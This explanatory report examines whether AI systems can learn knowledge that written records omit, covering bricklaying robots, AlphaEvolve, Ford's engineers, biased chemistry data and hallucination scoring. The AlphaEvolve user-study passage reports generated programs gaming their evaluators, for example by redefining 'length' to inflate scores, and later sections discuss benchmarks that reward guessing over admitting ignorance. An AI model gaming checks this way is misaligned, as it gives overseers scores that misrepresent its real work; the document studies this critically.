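Monumental, an Amsterdam company, builds robots that lay bricks. According to IO+'s *How Monumental taught robots to think like masons* (2026), it has more than 150 and has built over 100 homes in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. La Nación reports that the company interviewed bricklayers early on and got vague answers, such as that they had always done it that way. It learned more from hours of video, which showed the bricklayers vibrating their hands slightly as they pressed a brick into the mortar. This helps the mortar enter the brick's pores and makes a stronger bond. Monumental designed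 its robots to make the same movement.

La Nación adds that looking at thousands of finished walls would not reveal the best way to build one. This fits Ide's picture of the trainee who has to work beside the expert. The movement might make a wall stronger, but many other techniques could produce an equally strong wall. The University of Waterloo's *Researchers using AI to learn from expert bricklayers* (2017) describes a similar discovery, in which motion sensors and AI software showed that expert bricklayers used previously unidentified techniques to limit the strain on their joints, which a finished wall would not show.

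The Monumental story is better evidence that bricklayers have unwritten knowledge than that models can learn it. According to La Nación, the company spotted the movement in the video and then built it into the robots, so it isn't clear that a model found it. La Nación also gives no figure for how much the movement strengthens a wall.

The tutors, investors and bricklayers all had unspoken knowledge that could be recorded, but in each case people had to make the useful record on purpose. Researchers asked expert tutors for replies, Bridgewater's investors corrected labels, and Monumental had to study video. O'Connor mentions that Ford rehired veteran engineers to train its automated quality systems. A general model gets none of these records from ordinary training, which may be why the ones Bridgewater tried did so badly at first.

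Workers may also refuse to share what they know. La Nación describes a survey by Danielle Li of MIT and her colleagues in which American workers said they could hide much valuable information from their employers. In a related experiment, people were less willing to sell their survey answers after watching a video about how such data could train AI.

### Facts that leave no trace

A model cannot get more information about a fact than its data contain. Let F be the missing fact, D everything the model has to learn from, and M the trained model. If F can affect M only through D, then

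I(F; M) ≤ I(F; D),

where I is the information that one thing gives about another. If the data contain no trace of the fact, the right-hand side is zero, and neither a larger model nor longer training will help.

Whether a model can find a trace of a fact depends on which data it has. In the pump example, the drawings contained no sign of the taller tank, but an old purchase order for the stronger pump would have been a clue. The practice at the Petrolia plant would have been harder to detect. As long as the operators' careful watching prevented overflows, records of the tank levels would have looked much the same as they would with an automatic cut-out. Only a record of what the operators did could have shown that they were preventing the overflows.

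People may also fail to record a fact because it seems too obvious. Chatterji and colleagues describe NotCo, a company that uses an AI system called Giuseppe to design plant-based versions of animal foods. Giuseppe had data on ingredients, chemistry and earlier recipes, but one of its early formulas for milk contained dill and came out green. Anyone in the kitchen could see the problem, so NotCo had chefs and food scientists make and taste the formulas, then fed their judgments back to Giuseppe, which added information that the original data lacked. By 2021, more than twenty chefs and food scientists were testing over a hundred recipes a month.

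A large dataset can still omit the case that matters. Wessling (2026), in *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction*, reports that Monumental had trained its vision software on red bricks and some lighter ones. A couple of weeks before one of its early jobs, the company learned that the bricks would be pitch black. The software could not recognise them until Monumental collected new data and retrained it.

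### What experts did and what worked

A model that learns from experts' decisions will also learn any mistake they share, even if the record of those decisions is perfect. Before the foundations of the two offshore wind farms began to fail, any engineer who followed the standard would have used the same wrong value. That value would have appeared throughout the designs used to train a model, and adding more of them would have made the error look better established.

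Agreement with experts therefore only loosely limits how often a model is right. Suppose that experts answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and a model agrees with them 85% of the time. The model could be right anywhere from 65% of the time, if it disagrees with them only where they are right, to 95%, if it disagrees only where they are wrong. Bridgewater's 84.7% also measures agreement, and nobody has published how often its investors' own choices turn out well.

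Experts also do things that make no difference, such as machining a TEA laser's electrodes very precisely. A model trained only on the practice of a laboratory that did this would learn both the precise machining and the short wire, and have no reason to treat either as more important. To tell which one matters, it would need records of both failed and working lasers, with the wire length and electrode shape of each.

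## The case that feedback from the world can replace missing knowledge

The view that feedback can make up for gaps in a model's training data relies on practical trials. For example, a laboratory that wanted to know whether a TEA laser needs a short wire, precise electrodes or both could build several lasers that differ in wire length and electrode precision, then see which ones work.

Silver and Sutton (2025), both pioneers of reinforcement learning, make the general case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. A reinforcement learning system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward, and they argue that what it can learn depends on where that reward comes from.

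### Opinions and consequences

Developers often train language models on what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement. An expert judges a model's proposal before anyone has tried it, and training makes the model produce more proposals of the kind that experts approve. Silver and Sutton say this usually imposes "an impenetrable ceiling", because the model cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

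A grounded reward is based on the consequences of an action. For a language tutor it might be the pupil's exam results, and for a health assistant a mix of resting heart rate, sleep and activity. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tastes. An expert who only reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will taste good is prejudging it, so that prediction is not a grounded reward.

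Suppose engineers who thought the laser's electrodes should be precisely machined had trained a model by rating its designs. They would have given electrodes made of banister rail a low mark, and the model would have learned to avoid them. If the designs had instead been rated by switching the laser on, the banister-rail design would have got a high mark, since an American laboratory had a working laser with such electrodes.

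The ceiling depends on what raters can recognise, which may be well above what they can do. A rater may see that a proof is right even if he could never have found it. But a rater can't lower a pump's score because of a tank he has never heard of, so the ceiling still applies when raters lack the relevant facts.

Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows that a system can achieve a lot with a reliable checker, but a proof checker applies rules that people already know. For engineering, Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a system for designing materials that are strong in a simulator,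 which also contains only what its builders put into it. Their examples from health and climate are proposals that no experiments yet support.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve runs a feedback loop on computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe four steps.

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores.
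2. AlphaEvolve shows a language model some earlier programs with their scores and asks for a change.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program, usually on small tests first and on harder ones if it does well.
4. AlphaEvolve stores the program and its scores in a database, from which it picks examples for the next request. It favours high scores but keeps some variety.

The loop repeats thousands of times. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one that made many suggestions and a stronger one that occasionally made better ones. Their weights stayed fixed, so the system stored what it learned in the database. This resembles the office of temporary workers in Lee's comparison, except that each newcomer gets a measured score for everything the others tried.

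The models in this loop hardly need to judge their own work, because most of their suggestions can be useless as long as a few are good and the evaluator identifies them. Users can ask a model to grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity, but the evaluation relies mainly on running the program. Novikov and colleagues also tested a version that gave the models the same starting program every time instead of the best results so far. It did worse on both mathematical problems they tried.

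### A scheduler and a circuit

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has processor capacity, the spare capacity is stranded, because no further job fits. AlphaEvolve looked for a better formula for ranking the machines that could take a given job. The formula it found is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. A job that would take 20% of each gives a score of −2.4. On a machine where it would take 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory, the score is −4.75, so Borg prefers the first machine. Two such jobs on the second machine would leave 80% of its processor capacity but only 20% of its memory, and a third would not fit.

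Google's team provided the evaluator, a simulator that replayed past workloads from the company's data centres. The team then tested the formula on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, deployed it across all the data centres and measured again. On average it recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have been stranded. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The 0.7% is the company's own figure, but it was measured in real use. Nobody had to tell the model what mix of jobs Google runs, because the mix affected the simulator's scores.

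The chip result is weaker. AlphaEvolve had to reduce the area and power of an arithmetic circuit in TPUs, the chips Google uses to train its models, without changing what the circuit computes. It removed some unnecessary bits. The chip's designers checked that the new version was correct, and Google included it in a forthcoming TPU. But Novikov and colleagues report that the software that turns circuit designs into physical circuits had independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway.

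Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports that engineers now regularly use the system in designing the next generation of TPUs. It also reports customer results, including a 10.4% improvement in routing at the logistics company FM Logistic. The update does not describe the evaluators or checks behind these results, and it names no successor to AlphaEvolve.

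A related DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, combines evolutionary search with a proof checker. Perlavisión's *De Google DeepMind, llega una IA para las matemáticas* reports that it solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences. Some mathematicians replied that several of the solutions were already in the literature or answered reworded versions of the problems. The checker can establish that a proof is correct, but not whether it is useful.

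### What a test adds to the 100 designs

Testing can overcome the limit on review described in the shared-gap argument. In the earlier example, a careful review of 100 designs approved 80, of which 50 were useful and 30 would fail for an unrecorded reason. Suppose someone builds a prototype of each approved design and runs it under real conditions. If this test catches 80% of the hidden failures, or 24 of the 30, and passes every useful design, 56 designs remain, of which 50, or 89%, are useful.

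Nobody has stated the missing fact, and the test may not reveal it. An engineer might learn only that 24 prototypes did not work. Designs that looked alike on paper behaved differently as prototypes because real conditions affected them.

A useful design always passes this test and a hidden failure passes 20% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that a design is useful by five, from 50:30 to 250:30. A pass carries 2.32 bits of evidence, compared with 0.74 for the first approval and none for later ones. The test raises the discrimination score among the 80 designs from 0.50 to 0.90.

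| Checks so far | Designs left | Useful | Share useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful review | 80 | 50 | 62.5% |
| Five careful reviews | 80 | 50 | 62.5% |
| One review and one test | 56 | 50 | 89.3% |
| One review and two different tests | 51.2 on average | 50 | 97.7% |

The last row assumes that the second test also catches 80% of the failures that reach it. Repeating the first test might achieve much less, because the six failures it missed may pass every time. Real tests also reject some good work. If the first test wrongly rejected five useful designs, the share of useful designs among those remaining would still be 88% (45 of 51).

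### Four conditions on a useful test

The calculation assumes that the test result depends on the hidden fact. A manufacturer could test the replacement pump on a bench set to the 22 metres calculated from the drawings and see it perform perfectly. Every pump with the same hidden fault would also pass, and the useful share would stay at 62.5%. The test has to include the 35-metre lift, which in practice means running the pump at the plant or measuring the pressure there. Google's simulator met this condition because it replayed real workloads. Even then, a pump that works at one plant may fail at another.

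The test must also be affordable. If a useful design earns £10,000 and a failure loses £20,000, as before, building the 56 designs that pass would earn £500,000 and lose £120,000. The £380,000 gain makes the test worth up to £4,750 for each of the 80 designs, compared with £6,250 for a perfect test. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. Few companies could afford to test prototypes as extensively, and Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need manual experiments from the system's scope.

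The result has to arrive while someone can still use it. A thousand week-long trials run one after another would take about 19 years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge the problem and give the example of a new drug, which needs real-world trials however fast an AI system designs it. The wind-farm foundations began to fail early enough to expose the error in the standard, but if the fault had taken longer to show, engineers might have built it into many more wind farms before anyone noticed.

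Finally, a failed test must do no serious harm. The overflow at the Petrolia plant revealed how much depended on the operators' unwritten practice, but it also forced an evacuation. Google's scheduler was much safer to try. It ranked only machines that Borg had already found able to run the job, so a bad formula would mainly have wasted capacity.

### Who decides what to measure

The main objection to this view is that a feedback loop improves whatever it measures, and somebody has to choose the measure. If that person lacks the critical context, the test will lack it too. If a model had redesigned the pumping at Petrolia and its evaluator had scored how quickly and reliably each arrangement moved the oleum, the emergency power supply would have done well, because it kept the pumps running when the normal supply would have cut out. Only someone who knew why the cut-out mattered would have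 thought to score what happened when a tank was nearly full.

Silver and Sutton answer that users can steer and correct the measure. They propose a second learning system that chooses the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, it might combine her heart rate, sleep and steps into a score for the main system to learn from. She would occasionally report how satisfied she was, and the second system would adjust how it calculates the score. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a great deal of automatic learning. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming those goals, and they say it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

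The objection overstates what this reply requires of people. A user need not state the missing fact in advance, or even know it, as long as she recognises a bad result. But she can correct only what she notices, so a version of the ceiling still applies. An operator will notice that a pump delivers no water, but may not notice that it will wear out in three years instead of ten until it is too late to change the order. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a response to the essay, accepts much of its forecast about what such systems will be able to do but strongly disputes that the essay's authors know, even in outline, how to make them follow human wishes.

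People who used AlphaEvolve constantly had to correct their measures of success. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. By then, an AI assistant drafted the evaluator from the user's description. In the developers' own tests, both the description and the draft were sometimes wrong at first, so the interface let users run a quick trial before starting a search that could last for days.

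One mathematician wanted to slice a set of edges with as few hyperplanes, or flat cuts, as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions couldn't show whether the search was getting closer. Rewarding cuts that sliced most of the edges would have measured progress, but the mathematician warned that in this kind of problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested giving partial credit with a heavy penalty for each missed edge. Designing the score required both the mathematician's knowledge of the problem and the team's knowledge of the search.

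High scores could also be worthless. One program raised its score by creating a new type of list and redefining "length" for it. A user said that experiments that seemed to be doing well were often cheating. An automatic reviewer with a list of known tricks caught many of the common ones before the search began, but new ones kept appearing. The mathematicians found these by looking at the shapes and numbers the programs produced, then changed the evaluator and started again.

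The study supports both sides. The first measure was often wrong, which supports the objection, but people fixed it by seeing what went wrong, as Silver and Sutton expect. Several of the mathematicians' results went into published papers. But the mathematicians were experts who could inspect an answer within days and lost little except computing time when an answer was bad. Bäuerle and colleagues, who all work at Google DeepMind, drew on interviews and logs and do not report how often cheating went unnoticed.

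### Reed's version of the objection

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) applies the objection to AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people target it. Reed argues that isolated systems would get better at their tests without getting better at most of the jobs the tests stand for.

He gives two reasons why simulated practice would not solve this. First, a system cannot tell whether it has improved at a task it does not yet understand, because it would have to write the test itself. Second, some of the information does not exist until people act. Buyers reveal what they want by what they buy, so no simulator can contain their choices in advance. Reed doubts that any AI company has data that could show which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He thinks AI could speed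 up drone design, but he is highly sceptical that a future model could produce a better drone without getting advice from someone at the front or seeing its first prototypes crash.

His best evidence is about software. He says human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test built from real programming problems. Passing was a proxy measure, and the maintainers also wanted other things. Otherwise he relies mainly on analogies, and he warns at the start that his claims are "bombastic".

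Reed's argument counts against closed loops more than against feedback from the world. Like Silver and Sutton, he thinks a system needs real consequences to learn from, and he expects them to come slowly and expensively, as companies put models to work. Google's scheduler shows that good results in simulation can carry over to real use, but Google owned the machines, had years of records from them and could measure the whole fleet afterwards. Reed makes an exception for coding, where AI companies are their own customers. A company that designed pumps or drones for other people would first have to persuade them to share how the products performed.

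## How much of engineering practice the written record omits or gets wrong

The three views differ in how much they assume the written record leaves out. If it omits only a few local details, an AI system can judge most of its work and ask about the rest. If it omits most of what engineers rely on, the system's approval of its own design is weak evidence that the design is useful. No study could measure the whole gap as a percentage, because that would require a list of everything engineers know. Researchers have instead asked workers what their employers never recorded, and compared chemists' reported results with the results of repeating their experiments.

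### What workers say their employers never wrote down

La Nación's account of workers who hide knowledge from their employers came from a survey in *Labor as Capital*, a paper by economists at Harvard and MIT (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025). They asked 1,039 full-time American workers about expertise that their employer had not recorded and might lose if they left. The survey covered nine areas, from software to troubleshooting. In client work, communication, project management and data analysis, more than 80% of workers said they had "some" or "a lot" of such expertise, and at least 40% said "a lot". About 60% had information relevant to their work in private messages, and a similar share had some in private AI chats.

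These figures are people's opinions of their own knowledge. The survey did not test whether that knowledge was really missing from the employer's files, or whether it was useful. A scientist who believed that a TEA laser needed precisely machined electrodes might have answered "a lot" because of that belief. The 80% figure is also not specific to engineering, since the most common jobs in the sample were in management, computing and finance, and 72% of the workers managed other people.

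In one respect, the survey understates how much context a general-purpose model lacks. It compares what workers know with what their employer has on file, and the model has usually not been trained on those files either.

Customer support provides a measurement that doesn't depend on opinion. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes a company that gave more than 5,000 support workers an assistant trained on the conversations of their most successful colleagues. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most. The best workers evidently had know-how that the company's training had not passed on to the others. The assistant could learn it only because support conversations leave transcripts, whereas an engineer may leave no record of the layouts rejected before the final one.

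Workers can also keep knowledge out of the record on purpose. Cullen and colleagues showed some participants a two-minute video about companies that train AI on recordings of people at work. The others saw a similar video that did not mention the source of the training data. People who learned about the recordings scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share what they knew.

That index measures what people said they would do. In a later version of the study, with 971 participants, the economists offered $10 for permission to use survey answers the participants had already given. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that 41% of those who had seen the video about training refused the money, compared with 25% of the others. These refusals are better evidence than stated intentions, but the participants were protecting their income from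 online surveys, and an engineer asked to explain a design to a company system might or might not refuse.

### Two readings of Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026, Ford said that it had added about 350 experienced engineers over three years, and many newspapers and websites reported this as a defeat for AI. Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering at Ford, gave them good reason by saying that the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and "ingesting the design requirements that we had" would produce a high-quality car (Rosenholtz, *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*). He also said that experienced people had left before they could pass on what they knew, so the automated tools amplified weak inputs instead of catching design flaws (The Next Web, *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers*, 2026).

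On this reading, Ford's reliance on its design requirements proved expensive because they covered only the part of its engineers' knowledge that somebody had written down, and that part was not enough.

O'Connor reads the same events differently. She argues that the veterans were hired to improve the machines, not to replace them. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that they reprogram AI tools and teach junior staff. Ford also kept expanding its automated inspection. A vision system that uses ordinary smartphones to check items such as hose and electrical connections now runs in 33 plants.

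On both readings, the tools lacked something the veterans knew. The readings differ on whether the veterans could transfer it, and Ford's results can't settle that because the veterans also run weekly design reviews where they look for likely failures themselves. If they catch a bad bracket in a review, the car improves whether or not any AI system has learned from them.

The headlines also oversimplified the story. Ford later told Rosenholtz's site that the 350 came from "internal promotions or new talent", so not all of them were rehired. In its own announcement, Ford (2026) said it had hired roughly 300 veterans and did not mention a failure of AI.

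That announcement celebrated Ford's first place among mainstream brands in JD Power's survey of new-car quality. Ford had been tenth the year before, and it cut reported problems by 41 per 100 vehicles, to 152. The veterans were not responsible for all of this improvement. Ford also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, brought suppliers into the design process earlier and overhauled its software testing. Its largest improvement, which it attributes to software, was in infotainment. JD Power's *Connectivity Problems Hamper Major Improvements in New-Vehicle Quality* (2026) found that quality had risen across the industry.

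The survey also covers only an owner's first 90 days. By late June, Ford had issued 51 recalls in 2026, covering more than 11 million vehicles, which The Next Web says was more than double the next-closest manufacturer. Ford's chief operating officer calls recall costs a lagging measure and expects newer cars to need fewer repairs. A 90-day survey can't confirm that, though he may be right.

Ford's experience does show that a large manufacturer found its written requirements inadequate and paid hundreds of people to supply what was missing. A count of the design faults that the veterans caught and the AI tools had missed would give a much better idea of how much was missing.

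### Failed reactions in old notebooks

Chemistry gives better measurements, because laboratory notebooks often record the failures that journal articles leave out. In 2016, a team at Haverford College in Pennsylvania used such notebooks to predict which mixtures would form crystals when heated with water in a sealed vessel, a method called hydrothermal synthesis (Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues, *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, 2016). The data covered nearly 4,000 experiments, and the team had to copy out the failed ones from unpublished notes, according to Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016).

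When the team then tried new ingredients, ChemistryViews reports, reactions recommended by the resulting model succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for experienced chemists. This shows that a model trained on failures as well as successes can be useful, but not how much of its advantage came from the failures, because it was compared with people rather than with a model trained only on successes.

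Other evidence suggests that data from failed experiments is useful. *Survey on Recent Progress of AI for Chemistry* (2025) describes researchers who used a robot to recreate failed attempts at making a metal-organic framework, a porous crystal. After adding those failures to their data, they found the best recipe anyone had reported.

Suppose one recipe works 60% of the time and another 20%, chemists try each 100 times, and journals print every success but only one failure in ten. Readers will see 60 successes and 4 failures for the better recipe, so it will appear to work 94% of the time. They will see 20 successes and 8 failures for the worse one, which will appear to work 71% of the time. A model that learned from the journals would be far too confident about both recipes but would still rank them correctly. Omitting failures at random therefore mainly harms calibration, and someone who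 knew how many failures were missing could correct for it.

### Experiments that nobody tried

Besides omitting failures, the written record reflects chemists' choices about what to try. Three years later, a Haverford team that included several of the same researchers studied those choices in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019). The team looked at crystals that form around amines, a family of nitrogen-containing molecules. A public database held 5,010 such structures, made with 415 different amines. Seventy of those amines, or 17%, appeared in 79% of the structures.

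Jia and colleagues tested whether the popular amines worked better and found no sign that they did, so chemists seem to have kept using them because other chemists had. The team chose 55 amines that anyone could buy at similar prices, 27 of them popular and 28 unpopular or absent from the database. They ran about ten reactions with each, picking the acidity and the quantity of amine at random within sensible limits. At least one good crystal formed for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the other 28 (75%), a difference that could easily be chance.

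The laboratory's own notebooks showed the same habit. Over three years, three students had run 557 reactions of one type, almost all at a pH of 8, because the first published report had used that value. The random experiments worked across a wide pH range.

Jia and colleagues then trained one set of simple prediction programs on reactions that chemists had chosen and another on random ones. They tested the best program from each set on 110 new reactions with amines that appeared in neither program's training data.

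| | Trained on chemists' choices | Trained on random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Accuracy on new reactions | 69% | 79% |
| Discrimination score | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Successful reactions it identified | 46% | 85% |

Of the 110 reactions, 41 succeeded, so a program that always predicted failure would have been right 63% of the time. The program trained on chemists' choices was only slightly more accurate.

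This training set already included the chemists' failures, and nobody had run the experiments it lacked, so publishing every failed experiment would not have fixed it. The chemists' narrow choice of experiments damaged the program's ability to tell good reactions from bad ones, whereas the made-up journals mostly spoiled calibration.

The errors were also unexpectedly pessimistic. The two programs disagreed about 23 of the reactions. Each time, the one trained on chemists' choices predicted failure, and it was wrong in 16 of those cases. A model trained only on published successes will tend to overpredict success, but this one predicted failure under conditions that rarely appeared in its training data.

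The chemists' record was still useful for familiar chemistry. In a follow-up, the team ran reactions that only one of the two programs predicted would work. For two amines, each program made predictions that the other did not, and the one trained on chemists' choices did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 against 12 in 20. For six other amines, only the program trained on random choices made such predictions, and it found at least one working reaction for each.

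A larger record doesn't necessarily help either. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) assembled about 10,000 published examples of Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a reaction that joins two molecular fragments. They trained several kinds of model, from simple to advanced, to predict the best conditions. None made useful predictions, even when it had to choose only the solvent and the base. Beker and colleagues name chemists' personal preferences, the ingredients chemists had available and the lack of failures in the data as possible causes. They couldn't separate these causes because they had no equivalent of Jia's random experiments.

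### Whether language models inherit the bias

All three chemistry studies used specialised programs trained on hundreds or thousands of reactions. A large language model is also trained on textbooks, which explain why reactions fail, so it might be able to correct for what journals omit. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) asserts that systems trained on the published record inherit its bias towards success. It calls on each field to decide what makes a failure report useful and to reward researchers for publishing such reports.

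*Crucible* (2026), a set of chemistry research tasks for AI agents, comes closest to a direct observation. One task asked the model GLM-5.3 to predict a reaction's yield, the amount of product as a share of the most that could form. The mixture contained an additive that might stop the palladium catalyst from working. GLM-5.3 dismissed this possibility as "speculative" and predicted a yield of 80%, but the measured yield was 0.5%.

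GLM-5.3's error was optimistic, as one would expect from a model that had read mostly about reactions that worked. But this is a single prediction, and the model itself raised the possibility of poisoning. *Crucible* classes the case as one in which general expectations outweighed evidence about the particular reaction. Selective reporting could have produced those expectations, but so could a habit of setting aside anything unusual. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could ask models to predict the outcomes of many unpublished failed reactions, then train copies of the models on other failures and see whether their predictions became less optimistic.

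There is more evidence that language models do badly where the record is thin. *Large Language Models to Accelerate Organic Chemistry Synthesis* (2025) introduces Chemma, a language model trained on a large collection of reactions. Chemma could not give effective answers about a previously unreported reaction until chemists gave it feedback. In *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had to work backwards from a product to the ingredients that would make it. Its accuracy was about 83% for known types of reaction and 25% for unknown ones. That drop exaggerates the effect of unfamiliarity, because the model also got up to five worked examples for each known type and none for the unknown ones.

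### Entries that are wrong

The offshore wind farms showed what one wrong value in a design standard can cost, but one case can't show how often engineers' records are wrong. Research on chemical databases suggests that errors can be common even in data that specialists use every day. *Dataset Bias in the Natural Sciences* finds that mislabelled entries are prevalent in the reaction collections used to train prediction programs, and it advises researchers to concentrate on removing outliers, not just on fitting the data they have.

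Removing outliers works for errors that look odd, such as a typing mistake that gives one reaction an impossible product. It would have missed the wrong value in the wind-farm standard and treated a correct design as the outlier.

*Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry* describes what may be a similar problem in its own test. Every model tested kept failing on a few rare kinds of reaction, and the paper suggests that wrong labels and poor examples made those questions impossible to answer properly. If so, some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct.

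Errors in the written record can mislead the people who evaluate a model as well as the model itself. Suppose 10% of the answers in a test set are wrong. A model that always answered correctly would score 90%, while one that had learned the same errors from its training data could score 100%. A company choosing between them by score would pick the less accurate one. If developers also used those answers to reward a model during training, they would teach it to replace correct answers with incorrect ones.

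### Why a wrong record can be worse than a gap

If the plant's drawings had left out the tank's height, the model could not have calculated the pump's power and would have asked for the missing figure. Because the drawing gave a height of 18 metres, the model completed the calculation. A careful model might then have checked the height against other documents, which can make matters worse.

Suppose that nine in ten of a plant's documents give the right height for a tank, and that a wrong one is equally likely to show any of ten wrong heights. A model finds a drawing and a maintenance manual that agree. If their heights came from independent measurements, both would be right in 81% of cases. Both would be wrong in 1%, and they would show the same wrong height in a tenth of those cases, or 0.1% overall. The probability that the agreed height is right would then be 81 / 81.1, or 99.9%.

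Now suppose that whoever wrote the manual copied the height from the drawing. The two will always agree, but the height will still be right only 90% of the time. A model that treated them as independent measurements would predict about one wrong height in 1,000 jobs and get 100. Before it consulted the manual, its estimate of the error rate would have been correct. The imaginary manager made the same mistake by counting each repeated approval of a design as new evidence, but the model made it by checking a second source, as a conscientious engineer would.

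An omission can be harder to spot than an error. At Petrolia, the drawings and procedures gave no sign that the operators' unwritten practice was missing. A wrong record can at least contradict another source. Checking the nameplate on the failed pump could have exposed the wrong lift, because the nameplate was not copied from the drawing. If five documents agree, a model would still need to find out how many of their writers measured the tank themselves, and the documents may not record this.

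## Whether models notice that a needed fact is missing or false

A model will look for a better source only if it suspects that the ones it has are incomplete or wrong, and models often answer without any sign of suspicion. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

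Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. Kalai and his three co-authors, most of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, think models learn from their training text to guess, and that developers' tests then discourage answers like "I don't know."

### Why a gap produces an answer

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text. An obituary usually gives a date of birth, and a writer who doesn't know the date tends to leave it out without comment. A model that imitates such text will complete "Adam Kalai was born on" with a date, even if it has never seen the right one.

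A gap in the training data does little harm when the missing fact follows a pattern. A model can form the plural of a rare word because most plurals follow a rule. But nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model that has never seen the date can only guess, and will be right about once in 365 attempts.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will be in this position using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text states a birthday 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. Those 200 are 20% of the statements, so the estimated chance that the next birthday to come up is missing from the text is also 20%. A model fresh from pretraining should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It may remember the 200 one-off birthdays perfectly, but they are used to estimate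 how many others it never saw. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears in the text many times.

The exact result covers facts that follow no pattern. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the text, and w is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the probabilities the model gives to pieces of text and how often they occur. If s is 20%, δ is zero and there are a billion examples, the error rate must be at least 19%. With only a million examples, the formula guarantees no more than about 8%. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had proved a simpler version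 that did not allow for "I don't know" as an answer.

The formula allows for models that never hallucinate. A developer could give a program a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and have it reply "I don't know" to everything else. The program would never hallucinate, but it would imitate ordinary text very badly, so δ would be large and the formula would not imply any errors. Developers also move models away from pure imitation in later training, and they could use that stage to teach a model to abstain.

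In the pump example, no text gave the height of the new tank, just as no text gives some people's birthdays. But someone who asks for a birthday names the fact the model needs, whereas the request for a pump did not mention a new tank.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, might give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers choose and adjust their models partly by such scores, so the scoring affects how the finished models behave.

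*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column below shows what each model would have scored if it had lost one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, one-point penalty |
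|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

By the usual measure o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take off points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. The instructions might ask it to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right can then expect

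p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. If t is 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points, so a model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. If t is 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. The same model expects to lose a point and should abstain.

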